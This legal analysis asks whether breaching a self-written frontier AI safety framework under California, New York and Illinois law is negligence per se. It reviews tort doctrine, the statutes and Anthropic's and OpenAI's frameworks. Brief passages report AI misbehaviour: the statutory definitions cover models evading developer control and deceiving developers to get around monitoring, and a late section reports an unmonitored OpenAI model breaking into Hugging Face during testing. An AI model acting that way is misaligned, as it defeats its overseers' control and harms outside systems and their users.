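# Can a developer's own safety framework set the legal standard? Negligence per se under the frontier AI statutes

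## How breaking a statute can prove negligence

Negligence per se is a rule of American tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Under this rule, breaking a suitable safety law without an excuse is itself a failure to take proper care, so the jury does not consider whether the conduct was reasonable. Many cases concern traffic. For example, a driver who runs a red light and hits someone cannot argue that a sensible driver might have done the same.

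Three states have recently passed laws that fit the rule less easily. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (the framework statutes) require the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document of protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The developer chooses what goes into its framework and may change it later.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a certain test before any new model goes on sale. It then sells a model without running the test, and someone suffers an injury that the test would probably have prevented. The developer has broken the statute, which required it to follow its own framework. Does that alone prove a failure of care, or must the injured person still persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have run the test? The relevant doctrine is more than a century old, and courts built it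 on cases about lamps, dogs, scaffolds and speed limits.

### What a violation can prove

The plaintiff in a negligence suit has to prove four things: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal link between breach and injury, and damage. Most suits are for ordinary negligence, where the duty is to act as a reasonably prudent person would and the jury decides from all the circumstances whether the defendant did so. A safety statute usually bears on breach. The Supreme Court of Texas explained in *Perry v. S.N. and S.N.* (1998) that a driver already owes care to everyone else on the road, and that the role of a traffic statute is "merely to define more precisely what conduct breaches that duty."

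How much a violation proves depends on the state. The usual illustration is *Martin v. Herzog*, a 1920 decision of the New York Court of Appeals. One night in 1915, William Martin and his wife were driving a buggy without the lights that the state's Highway Law required when a car hit it and killed him. His widow sued the car's driver, who had strayed from his side of the road. The driver replied that Martin had also been negligent, which could then defeat the whole claim. The trial judge told the jurors that they could consider the missing lights but that driving without them did not necessarily make Martin negligent, and the jurors found him blameless.

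The state's highest court held that the trial judge had misdirected the jury. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that driving without the lights was "more than some evidence of negligence. It is negligence in itself." Jurors, he wrote, have "no dispensing power" to relax a duty that a statute imposes. Kritchevsky (2018) reports in *What Does Law Have to Do With It?* that Seymour Thompson had used the term "dispensing power" in a 1901 treatise. Thompson complained that courts that treated a violation as mere evidence were giving juries the old power of English kings to set aside acts of the legislature.

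Cardozo's position is negligence per se. Once the jurors find that the buggy had no lights and that nothing excused the omission, they must find a breach. The trial judge had applied the weakest rule, under which a violation is only evidence of negligence and jurors may give it whatever weight they like. Some courts take a middle position and treat the violation as a presumption of negligence, so it counts as a breach unless the defendant rebuts it. In the District of Columbia, according to Associate Judge Washington in *Chadbourne v. Kappaz* (2001), a violator can escape the presumption by showing that she did everything a reasonably prudent person would have done to comply. The violation is then only evidence of negligence. When the presumption stands, courts there still call the violation negligence per se, so the labels courts use don't always match the definitions.

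None of the three effects decides the whole suit. *A Rationale of Negligence Per Se*, a student note in the *Indiana Law Journal*, states that negligence per se "does not mean liability per se". Cardozo wrote that a traveller without lights owes damages only if the missing lights helped to cause the accident. The plaintiff must also prove the extent of the damage, and the defendant can still raise any defence based on the plaintiff's own conduct.

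Under the evidence rule, the developer that skipped its test could contest breach by telling the jury that the test had become useless or that its engineers had used a better one. Under negligence per se, it could do so only if its explanation amounted to a recognised excuse.

Citing the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, Kritchevsky reports that a "strong majority" of American jurisdictions follow the per se rule. The defence lawyer who writes as Bexis on the Drug and Device Law blog lists Arkansas, Maryland, Michigan, New Jersey and Washington as states that do not recognise it. California, where SB 53 applies, has a presumption of negligence in section 669 of its Evidence Code.

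Some courts also give a rule different weight depending on who made it. Before *Martin*, New York's courts had held that breaking a city ordinance was only evidence of negligence. Cardozo noted that the distinction had been criticized but did not change it. Ohio's Supreme Court went further in *Chambers v. St. Mary's School* (1998), holding that breaking an administrative rule is never negligence per se. The court reasoned that agencies adopt perhaps hundreds of rules a year, and that changing what litigants must prove is a job for the legislature.

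### When a court will borrow a statute

Few safety statutes mention negligence suits. Courts must follow the legislature's decision on civil liability if it has made one. Otherwise, judges choose whether to borrow the statute as a standard of care, and they look for guidance to the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of common law.

Section 286 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, from 1965, provides that a court "may adopt" the requirements of a statute or regulation as the standard of conduct of a reasonable person. At least part of the law's purpose must be to protect a class of people that includes the plaintiff, and to protect the interest that was injured against the kind of harm and the particular hazard that occurred. Under Section 288B, an unexcused violation is negligence in itself if the court has adopted the law as the standard. Otherwise, the violation "may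 be relevant evidence" of negligence. A breach of a safety framework that does not qualify as negligence per se could therefore still reach the jury as evidence.

Section 14 of the newer *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) states the rule more bluntly: "An actor is negligent if, without excuse, the actor violates a statute". The rule applies only if the statute is meant to prevent the type of accident that occurred and the victim belongs to the class it protects. In practice, courts check whether a law defines the required conduct, whether the defendant violated it, whether the victim is in the protected class, and whether the harm is the type the law is meant to prevent.

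The last two exclude some plaintiffs even when the defendant clearly violated the statute. A law on guarding factory machinery may protect only employees, so an injured visitor could not rely on the owner's breach of it. In the English case of *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner ignored a rule requiring pens for livestock, and the animals washed overboard. The shipowner was not liable under that rule because Parliament had required the pens to prevent disease. Section 15 of the newer Restatement accepts five excuses for a violation: physical incapacity, a reasonable attempt to comply, excusable ignorance of the facts that trigger the duty, confusing presentation of the requirement to the public, and a greater danger in complying than in not complying.

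The word "may" in section 286 matters because the legislature's standard governs a civil suit "only because the court accepts it", in the words of *Clinkscales v. Carver*, a 1943 California case quoted in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld, 2014). Geistfeld's theory is that courts defer to a policy decision the legislature has already made that bears on the dispute, both out of respect for another branch of government and because legislatures are better placed to make such decisions. This helps explain why a plaintiff can meet every stated condition and still lose. For example, city ordinances often require landowners to clear snow from the pavement, but courts often refuse to hold an owner liable to a pedestrian who slips.

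In *Perry* the Texas court made its discretion explicit. Even after finding that the plaintiffs belonged to the protected class and had suffered the right type of harm, it asked whether tort liability for the violation would be "fair, workable, and wise". It weighed five matters:

- whether the statute is the only source of a duty to the plaintiff, or merely gives content to a duty that exists already;
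- whether it defines the required conduct clearly enough to put people on notice;
- whether it would create liability without fault;
- whether damages would be ruinous and out of proportion to the violation;
- whether the violation led to the injury directly or through the acts of others.

Several of these could matter to an AI developer, especially when a customer's misuse of the model is the immediate cause of the harm. But clarity has become a separate requirement in most states.

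### The specificity requirement

A law supports negligence per se only if it orders or forbids definite conduct. Courts phrase this specificity requirement in different ways, and *Chadbourne* shows how strict it can be. A two-year-old opened an unlocked back door and let the family's dog out. The dog bit another dog, and the man walking that dog grabbed the attacker by the collar, was dragged off his feet and needed thirty-eight stitches. The District's leash law provided that no owner "shall allow the animal to go at large". That rule seems definite, and the dog was clearly at large.

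The court nevertheless held the law too general. Whether the owners had "allowed" the escape depended on whether they had taken reasonable care to prevent it, so the jury would still have to decide the question that the statute was supposed to answer. A law must contain "specific guidelines to govern behavior", Washington wrote, and must not merely repeat the common-law duty of care. The opinion lists other rules that had failed because of a single vague word or phrase, among them a building code that required neighbouring structures to be "sufficiently supported".

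The Ohio Supreme Court stated the test most exactly in *Eisenhuth v. Moneyhon* (1954), which asked whether a jury could detect a violation "by finding a single issue of fact". Alaska's Supreme Court adopted the formula in 1973, and a student note in the *Alaska Law Review*, *Negligence Per Se and Broad Statutory Construction in Alaska* (1985), explains the reasoning. If a statute only tells people to be reasonable, an instruction based on it gives jurors nothing new to apply and may confuse them. If the judge has to define the statute's terms first, the jury applies the judge's standard instead of the legislature's. In *Supreme Beef Packers, Inc. v. Maddox*, a Texas appeals court contrasted a law that requires drivers to stop at a flashing red light, which leaves them no room for judgment, with a law that incorporates ordinary prudence, for which a separate question on negligence per se would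 be "redundant".

Lawyers also often quote Justice Thomas (1987), in *Short v. Spring Creek Ranch, Inc.*, a Wyoming case about a collision with a snowplow, for the rule that a law must "prescribe or proscribe specific conduct" and that "only a general or abstract standard of care" is not enough. This is a good summary of the rule, but the case is weak authority for it. Thomas was describing what Alaska's courts had held, and the plaintiffs lost because they had not supplied a trial transcript and had proposed a faulty instruction. Three of the five justices also joined separate opinions in which they preferred to treat every violation only as evidence of negligence. New Mexico's and New York's highest courts have since examined the wording of safety rules much more closely, in cases about guardrails and construction sites.

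*Perry* could hurt even a plaintiff with strong facts. The parents in that case alleged that three visitors to a day care centre had seen one of its operators abuse children and had told no one. In Texas, anyone who "has cause to believe" that a child may be suffering abuse commits a crime by knowingly failing to report it. The court agreed that eyewitnesses had such cause, but it still refused to base liability on the statute because it considered all the situations the statute covers. In many of them, people have only rumours or ambiguous bruises to go on, and a duty that depends on "difficult judgment calls" does not tell them clearly what to do.

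So a statute can be too vague to set the standard of care even when the defendant clearly violated it. The court added that a law can be too unclear for negligence per se without being unconstitutionally vague. By the same reasoning, a state might be able to fine a developer for breaking a provision of the developer's own framework, even if no court would use that provision as a standard of care in a private suit.

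### Why courts insist on definite rules

Fairness to the defendant is one reason to limit negligence per se to rules the defendant can be expected to know. When Alaska's Supreme Court adopted negligence per se in *Ferrell v. Baxter* (1971), it confined the doctrine to traffic law, because every driver has to pass a test on the rules of the road before getting a licence. Five years later, in a case about a badly built scaffold, the court extended it to contractors, reasoning that they could just as reasonably be expected to know their trade's safety code. An AI developer would find it harder than a driver to plead ignorance of a safety framework it wrote itself, but knowing the framework helps little if the wording doesn't settle what the developer has to do.

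A second reason is the division of work between judge and jury. Jurors can apply a rule without making policy if it depends on one fact, such as whether the lamp was lit. But when a rule depends on many circumstances, juries in negligence cases ordinarily weigh them, and a judge needs a justification for taking that job away from them.

The justification is respect for the legislature. A comment in the newer Restatement, quoted by Geistfeld, gives three grounds. First, it would be awkward for a court to approve as reasonable what the legislature has condemned as unlawful. Second, the legislature speaks for the whole community, so its judgment about proper conduct should prevail over that of any one jury. Third, if every jury decides a recurring question afresh, similar cases come out differently, litigation costs more, and people cannot tell in advance what the law expects. All three grounds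 are weaker when the statute is vague, because a legislature that has only told people to be careful has not chosen among precautions.

Critics reply that legislatures often choose bad rules, or chose them long ago. *A Rationale of Negligence Per Se* mentions a motorist held negligent for driving at seven miles an hour where the limit was six. Thomas gave weight to the same worry in *Short*, reasoning that some statutes are obsolete and that reasonable people do not blindly obey every rule in all circumstances. The objection has some force for AI, because a test that made sense when a developer wrote its framework may be pointless a few models later. But the developer, unlike the motorist, can change the rule by revising its framework.

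### Definite words and their author

Whether the framework statutes can support negligence per se depends on two separate questions: is the text definite, and does it matter who wrote it and who can change it?

Definiteness is hard to judge here because the duty is split between two texts. The statute orders the developer to follow its framework, and the framework contains the actual precautions. A court that read only the statute would find no description of safe conduct. A court that also read the framework would have to assess each provision separately. A promise to run a named test before release raises a single issue of fact, whether the developer ran it, but a promise to apply appropriate safeguards has the same weakness as the leash law.

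Who wrote a safety rule matters because negligence per se is a doctrine about public law. Kritchevsky gives the example of a hotel where a child drowns in an unfenced pool. If a statute required the fence, the hotel is generally negligent per se. If only an industry association's guidelines called for it, the jury weighs the guidelines along with the other evidence. The newer Restatement puts a private rule outside the doctrine "because it is issued by a private body". Alaska's Supreme Court reasoned similarly about a manual for contract jails in *Wilson v. City of Kotzebue* (1981). The manual contained a state agency's unenforceable recommendations, and breaking them was at most evidence of negligence.

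Kritchevsky doubts that courts have ever justified letting the view of generalist lawmakers bind a jury when that of expert engineers does not. Courts did not originally draw this distinction. In *Simpson v. Hand* (1841), the first American case to use the term "negligence per se", Pennsylvania's Supreme Court applied it to a ship anchored on a dark night without the customary lights, though no positive law required them. Kritchevsky would treat statutory violations as mere evidence of negligence too, which few courts have been willing to do. She also notes that courts do apply negligence per se to a private standard once a legislative body has ratified it, an exception that matters a great deal for AI.

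A frontier AI framework falls somewhere between the hotel's two kinds of rule, because a private company wrote it but a statute makes following it compulsory. Only one of the Restatement's three grounds for deference fully applies. It would be awkward for a court to approve conduct that the legislature made unlawful, and the legislature did condemn a failure to follow the framework. The superior judgment of the legislature is mostly missing, because no legislator considered whether the skipped test was worth running. Deference would also make the law less consistent, since two developers could omit the same test on equally dangerous models, and only the one that had promised to run it would be negligent per se.

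The developer's power to amend its own framework makes the problem harder. In *Martin*, Cardozo objected to jurors relaxing a duty that the legislature had fixed. Under the framework statutes, the developer can rewrite much of what its duty requires.

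## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

How far a developer can change its own legal duty depends on three acts that share most of their wording. The first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one that follows California's almost clause by clause. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their former size, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial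 Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The duty to follow a framework starts at a different time in each state. California's applies now. New York's begins on January 1, 2027, according to the codified law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The Illinois act takes effect on the same day, but its section 10 postpones the framework duty until January 1, 2028. The Illinois penalty section has no such delay, so throughout 2027 it will provide for fines on a developer that breaks its own framework, even though the act will not yet require anyone to have one. A penalty probably presupposes a duty, in which case the fines must wait too, but the text does not settle the point.

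All three acts require a safety framework only from large frontier developers. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller companies that train such models must publish some information and report incidents, but they don't need a framework.

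The acts define catastrophic risk narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour by the model:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
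- evading the control of its developer or user.

Someone hurt in a smaller accident may therefore struggle to show that a framework rule was meant to prevent that type of harm.

### Duties with fixed terms

The legislatures spelled out some duties in full. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report that includes the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A court could check compliance with most of these duties by reading the developer's website.

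Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The term covers four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

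Two of these events can involve just one injured person. Every framework must include a part that deals with such incidents, so some framework provisions may be intended to address harms well below the catastrophic scale. That would help a plaintiff who was the only person hurt.

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

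These reporting deadlines most resemble the traffic laws that courts are used to adopting as the standard of care. Whether a report arrived in time is usually a single question of fact, though a jury might have to decide when a belief became reasonable. But a late report rarely causes an injury. The 24-hour rule is the most likely exception, because a prompt warning could let people get out of danger.

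A large frontier developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months by default, but the developer may propose another reasonable schedule. In California it only has to inform the Office of Emergency Services of the schedule it chooses, while in New York and Illinois the state body has to agree.

The main differences between the acts are these:

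| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| What the framework describes | how the developer "approaches" ten topics | "in detail" how it "handles" them | how it "approaches" them |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
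| Finding about "due care" | yes | yes | no |
| Clause denying a private right of action | no | yes | yes |
| Yearly independent audit | no | no | yes |

### The order to follow the framework

In nearly identical sentences, the three acts require a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The words "comply with" make the framework binding, so the acts are more than disclosure laws. The penalty sections confirm this by listing failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" as a ground for a civil penalty.

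The duty to follow the framework is strict, with no exemption for developers that acted reasonably and in good faith. The acts do include such an exemption in their separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, which doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The severity of a breach affects only the size of the penalty, so a developer that promised ten tests and ran nine has violated the act even if nine were enough.

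Proving the breach may be easier than in many negligence cases, because the transparency report for each new model must summarise the risk assessments carried out under the framework and the other steps taken to fulfil it. If the developer in the earlier example skipped its promised test, the report will probably either omit the test or describe it falsely, and a false description could be a separate violation.

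Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. If the rule that a developer allegedly broke is redacted, a plaintiff might need a court order to read it, and the standard of care would come from text that the public cannot read.

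### Ten topics and no required precautions

The order to comply is only as definite as the document it refers to. The legislatures supplied a list of topics for that document. In the codified California version, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the framework has to describe how the developer approaches:

1. incorporating national, international and industry standards;
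2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. revisiting and updating the framework;
7. securing the weights of unreleased models;
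8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance to make sure these processes happen;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

None of these items, on its own, sets a precaution that a court could enforce. The second concerns thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so the company decides which capabilities count as dangerous and how to measure them. The third does not specify any mitigation. The fourth makes a review part of the release decision but does not forbid release after a bad result. Even outside assessment may be optional, because a developer could arguably comply by stating that it rarely or never uses third parties. The transparency report has to disclose only the "extent" of their involvement.

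The figures of 50 people and $1 billion only set how bad an outcome must be before the framework has to address it. No provision sets how likely such an outcome may be before a developer must hold a model back, so two companies could assess the same danger, choose very different limits, and both comply.

The list sets a minimum for what a framework must cover. A framework that omitted weight security would not meet the statute, and neither would a statement of values with no "technical and organizational protocols". An attorney general can seek a penalty for failure to publish a "compliant document". But a jury could not use this minimum to judge whether the precautions were any good.

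New York's wording is somewhat more demanding. The frameworks that California and New York require cover the same ten topics, and Morrison Foerster describes them as "identical", but the statutes introduce those topics differently. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. A company can describe an approach in terms of aims and principles, but to describe in detail how it handles something, it has to set out what it does.

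The difference could matter indirectly. If New York's attorney general treats vague frameworks as non-compliant, developers will have to write more specific provisions, which are the most likely to satisfy the specificity requirement. A company that publishes a single framework for the whole country would then be bound by the same detail in California. But each precise promise is another one the company can break, so its lawyers have a reason to supply as little detail as New York will accept. "In detail" is also a matter of degree, and it requires developers to describe their choices more fully without dictating what those choices must be.

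### Changing the framework

All three states have the same rules on changes to a framework. A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

No one has to approve a change to the framework. New York's legislature required a regulator's agreement when a developer wants a different schedule for its internal-risk summaries, so the lack of a similar requirement for the framework looks deliberate. The acts do not forbid a change that weakens the framework, and they set no standard for the justification, so public criticism is the main check. For example, an honest explanation that a test had become too expensive would seem to be enough.

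The acts also contain no rule on when a change takes effect. Their wording suggests that a developer modifies its framework before publishing the change. If so, the new version could bind the developer from the day it is adopted, before it is public. A developer could remove a test from its framework on Monday, release a model without running that test on Tuesday, and publish the new framework at the end of the month.

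A plaintiff would answer that the acts require the developer to publish and comply with the same framework, so the version on its website remains binding until another replaces it. This reading gives the public better notice and makes evasion harder. Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally to carry out its purposes, chiefly transparency. The 30-day allowance weakens the argument because it is most naturally read as time to announce a change that has already happened. A court would have to choose between these readings before deciding which version a developer had violated.

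Two smaller gaps make disputes more likely. The acts do not define "material", and they do not expressly require a developer to announce or justify smaller changes, although the general duty to publish the framework presumably covers the current text. Even a one-word edit can remove a duty, for example by changing "will test" to "may test".

However, the developer can limit its own freedom to change the framework. The sixth topic on the list is how the developer revisits and updates the framework. If it writes there that its board must approve every change, a change without that approval would violate the framework. The acts also leave open whether the new text would still take effect.

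### What the acts imply about negligence suits

None of the acts mentions negligence per se. A court deciding whether to use one of them as the standard of care would have to infer the legislature's intent from provisions written for other purposes.

Plaintiffs will probably start with the savings clauses. All three acts make their duties cumulative with those under other law, and provide that they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A developer that complies with a weak framework can therefore still be negligent if it fails to take ordinary care. The clauses also keep negligence suits available. But they don't show that breaching a framework should establish breach of the duty of care in such a suit, because the existing law they preserve includes the specificity requirement as well as negligence per se.

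California and New York included legislative findings, which the Illinois act lacks. The California Legislature declared its intent "to create more transparency, but collective safety will depend in part on" developers "taking due care", in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. Due care is a negligence term, so a plaintiff can argue that the legislature expected tort law to play a part. A developer can respond that the word "but" separates the two, so that the act provides transparency and the legislature left due care to the ordinary law. New York's version has "and" instead of "but", which slightly weakens the contrast. In both states, the reference to proportion fits ordinary negligence better than it fits a fixed rule, because it makes the care required depend on the circumstances.

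Both legislatures also found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, as "an industry best practice", but that not all of them supplied consistent and sufficient information. That is a complaint about disclosure, and neither legislature found that the precautions themselves were inadequate. A developer could therefore cite *Gorris v. Scott*, the case of the livestock washed overboard, and argue that if the framework duty exists to inform the public, physical injury is not the type of harm the duty was meant to prevent.

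The plaintiff's better evidence that these laws aim to prevent harm is their definition of a framework. It describes protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and it is hard to see why a legislature would make such protocols binding without hoping to prevent the harm. The duty to "implement" or "comply with" a framework also supports the plaintiff, but less strongly, because a legislature that only wanted to inform the public could have imposed it too. A framework that its developer ignores misinforms its readers.

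The enforcement provisions mostly help developers. In each state, the attorney general brings the action for civil penalties. California's SB 53 also lets whistleblowers sue, with attorney's fees if they win, but gives no similar right to people injured by a model. New York and Illinois expressly provide that their acts create no private right of action. This bars a suit based on the statute alone but does not expressly prevent a plaintiff from citing the violation in an ordinary negligence suit. SB 53 has no such clause, so plaintiffs in California face one fewer obstacle to using the presumption of negligence in the state's Evidence Code.

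New York's act seems to anticipate suits over injuries. Section 1427 preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor is responsible for "any alleged harm, injury or damage" from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. That argument could affect the severity of a penalty, but it would more naturally arise in a suit for damages.

The size of the penalties supports both sides. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while a risk counts as catastrophic at $1 billion in property damage. The penalty can't have been meant to compensate victims, so the legislature may have assumed that tort law would compensate them. A developer would reply that a legislature that set so low a cap did not expect the same violation to prove breach automatically in a suit for billions. Under *Perry*, disproportionate damages also count against borrowing a statute.

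### Rules, audits and federal law

New York could make the duties more precise by regulation. Under the New York State Assembly's matching bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a new office in the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed" and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. One example in the bill is a requirement to send frameworks to the office, which the act itself does not impose.

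The office could probably define "in detail" or "material modification", but its power to require every developer to run a particular test is less clear. Such a rule would add a safety duty to an act that otherwise leaves precautions to the developer, and the examples in the rulemaking section all concern information. Even a precise rule might carry less weight than a statute, since New York's courts have long distinguished the legislature's enactments from those of lesser bodies.

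EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that New York's new office had opened registration for large frontier developers, which must register by January 1, 2027, and that Attorney General Letitia James had formed a unit to enforce the act. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power over frameworks. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting rules that developers can follow instead of the state's, and the Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the law's definitions of covered models and developers.

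Illinois requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10, which includes the duty to follow its framework. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviation, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider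 a trial run before the duty begins.

Audits could gradually clarify what vague promises mean. An auditor cannot report on a promise of "appropriate safeguards" without deciding what counts as keeping it, and if several auditors settle on the same criteria, the industry will have a working definition. A published report of a material deviation would also be useful evidence for a plaintiff. But the auditor is a private party, and its criteria do not become law when it applies them. Because the audit measures the developer against the developer's own framework, an auditor could also find full compliance with a framework that requires very little.

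Congress could override all three states' laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a three-year federal override of state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws too. It would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Later that month News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026.

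The Illinois act already allows federal rules to replace some of its own requirements. The state's emergency management agency must designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its provisions on incident reporting and audits are equivalent or stricter and it is meant to address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. A developer may then follow the federal standard, and complies with the Illinois act to the extent that it does. Breaking the federal standard would violate the Illinois act. The similar provisions in California and New York cover only incident reporting, so a developer using them would still have to follow its own framework.

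## How definite the developers' published frameworks are

Because the legislatures left the choice of precautions to the developers, a plaintiff who wants a definite rule has to find one in the companies' own documents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve such documents, including Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. One common element is a capability threshold. The developer identifies abilities that would pose a severe risk and promises new mitigations for any model that has them. The promise is only as definite as the document's account of how the company decides that a model has reached the threshold and what it must then do.

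### The voluntary document and the legal one

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish two safety documents, and it matters which one a company has broken. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and said the older document would remain "our voluntary safety policy". The compliance framework sorts models into tiers by capability and covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control.

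OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also dates from 2023. OpenAI's critics were still citing the second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), when SB 53 came into force. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI added another document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which expressly states that it is the company's frontier AI framework under California law.

This division lets a company make its boldest promises only in the voluntary document and limit the legal document to safer ones. If Anthropic breaks a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, it has probably not violated SB 53's duty to comply. The jury could weigh the broken promise, as it could the industry guideline on pool fences, but negligence per se would not apply.

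A plaintiff could dispute the labels, because SB 53 defines a framework by its content and a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risk looks much like one. OpenAI's two documents also overlap. The company states that they "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the legal one refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how the company decides to release models. That reference may not make the appendix binding. Even if it did, the appendix would be of limited use to a plaintiff, because it gives the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate, who can act without the company's Safety Advisory Group.

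### Three kinds of clause

The clauses in these documents range from those that describe specific acts to those that only state hopes. The examples below come from OpenAI's legal framework and the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8.

| Kind of clause | Anthropic's voluntary policy | OpenAI's legal framework |
|---|---|---|
| Definite act | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | "OpenAI will complete a Framework Assessment at least once every 12 months" |
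| Definite act | "publicly share the updated version prior to or on its effective date" | "Model weights are protected through encryption (at rest and in transit)" |
| Act that depends on judgment | "We will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" | "OpenAI implements appropriate safety mitigations" |
| Act that depends on judgment | "make a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard" | no deployment without measures "that sufficiently minimize risk", if the remaining risk is too high |
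| Aim or reserved discretion | "These are not hard commitments but rather public goals" | "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" |
| Aim or reserved discretion | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | "We expect our approach will continue to evolve" |

Most of the definite clauses concern paperwork, and breaking them, like filing an incident report late, is unlikely to injure anyone. The encryption clause is more useful to a plaintiff because whether OpenAI had encrypted its weights is a single question of fact, and a thief who obtained unencrypted weights could do serious harm with them.

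OpenAI's framework also comes close to the promised test in the opening example. Before deployment, every model within its scope undergoes "a suite of scalable evaluations", meaning automated tests that estimate whether the model has reached a new tier of risk. Releasing a model with no such tests would clearly breach the framework. But the framework does not name the tests, so OpenAI could drop any one of them and still comply.

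Much of OpenAI's framework also describes present practice ("Model weights are protected") where a contract would make promises. The duty to comply presumably turns these descriptions into obligations, since a company can comply with a description of its conduct only by keeping it true. It is less clear how literally a court should take them.

OpenAI states in the same document that its "environments are continuously monitored". In mid-2026, one of the company's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A plaintiff could call this a breach of the framework. OpenAI could answer that the sentence comes from a passage on protecting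 its computers and weights, and is not a promise to monitor a model's behaviour. Although the sentence contains no vague adjective, a jury could not apply it until someone had decided what OpenAI must monitor and what it must look for.

Clauses that depend on judgment raise a different problem, because the documents usually specify who makes the judgment. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "make the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment". OpenAI's finding on whether a model has reached a threshold "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

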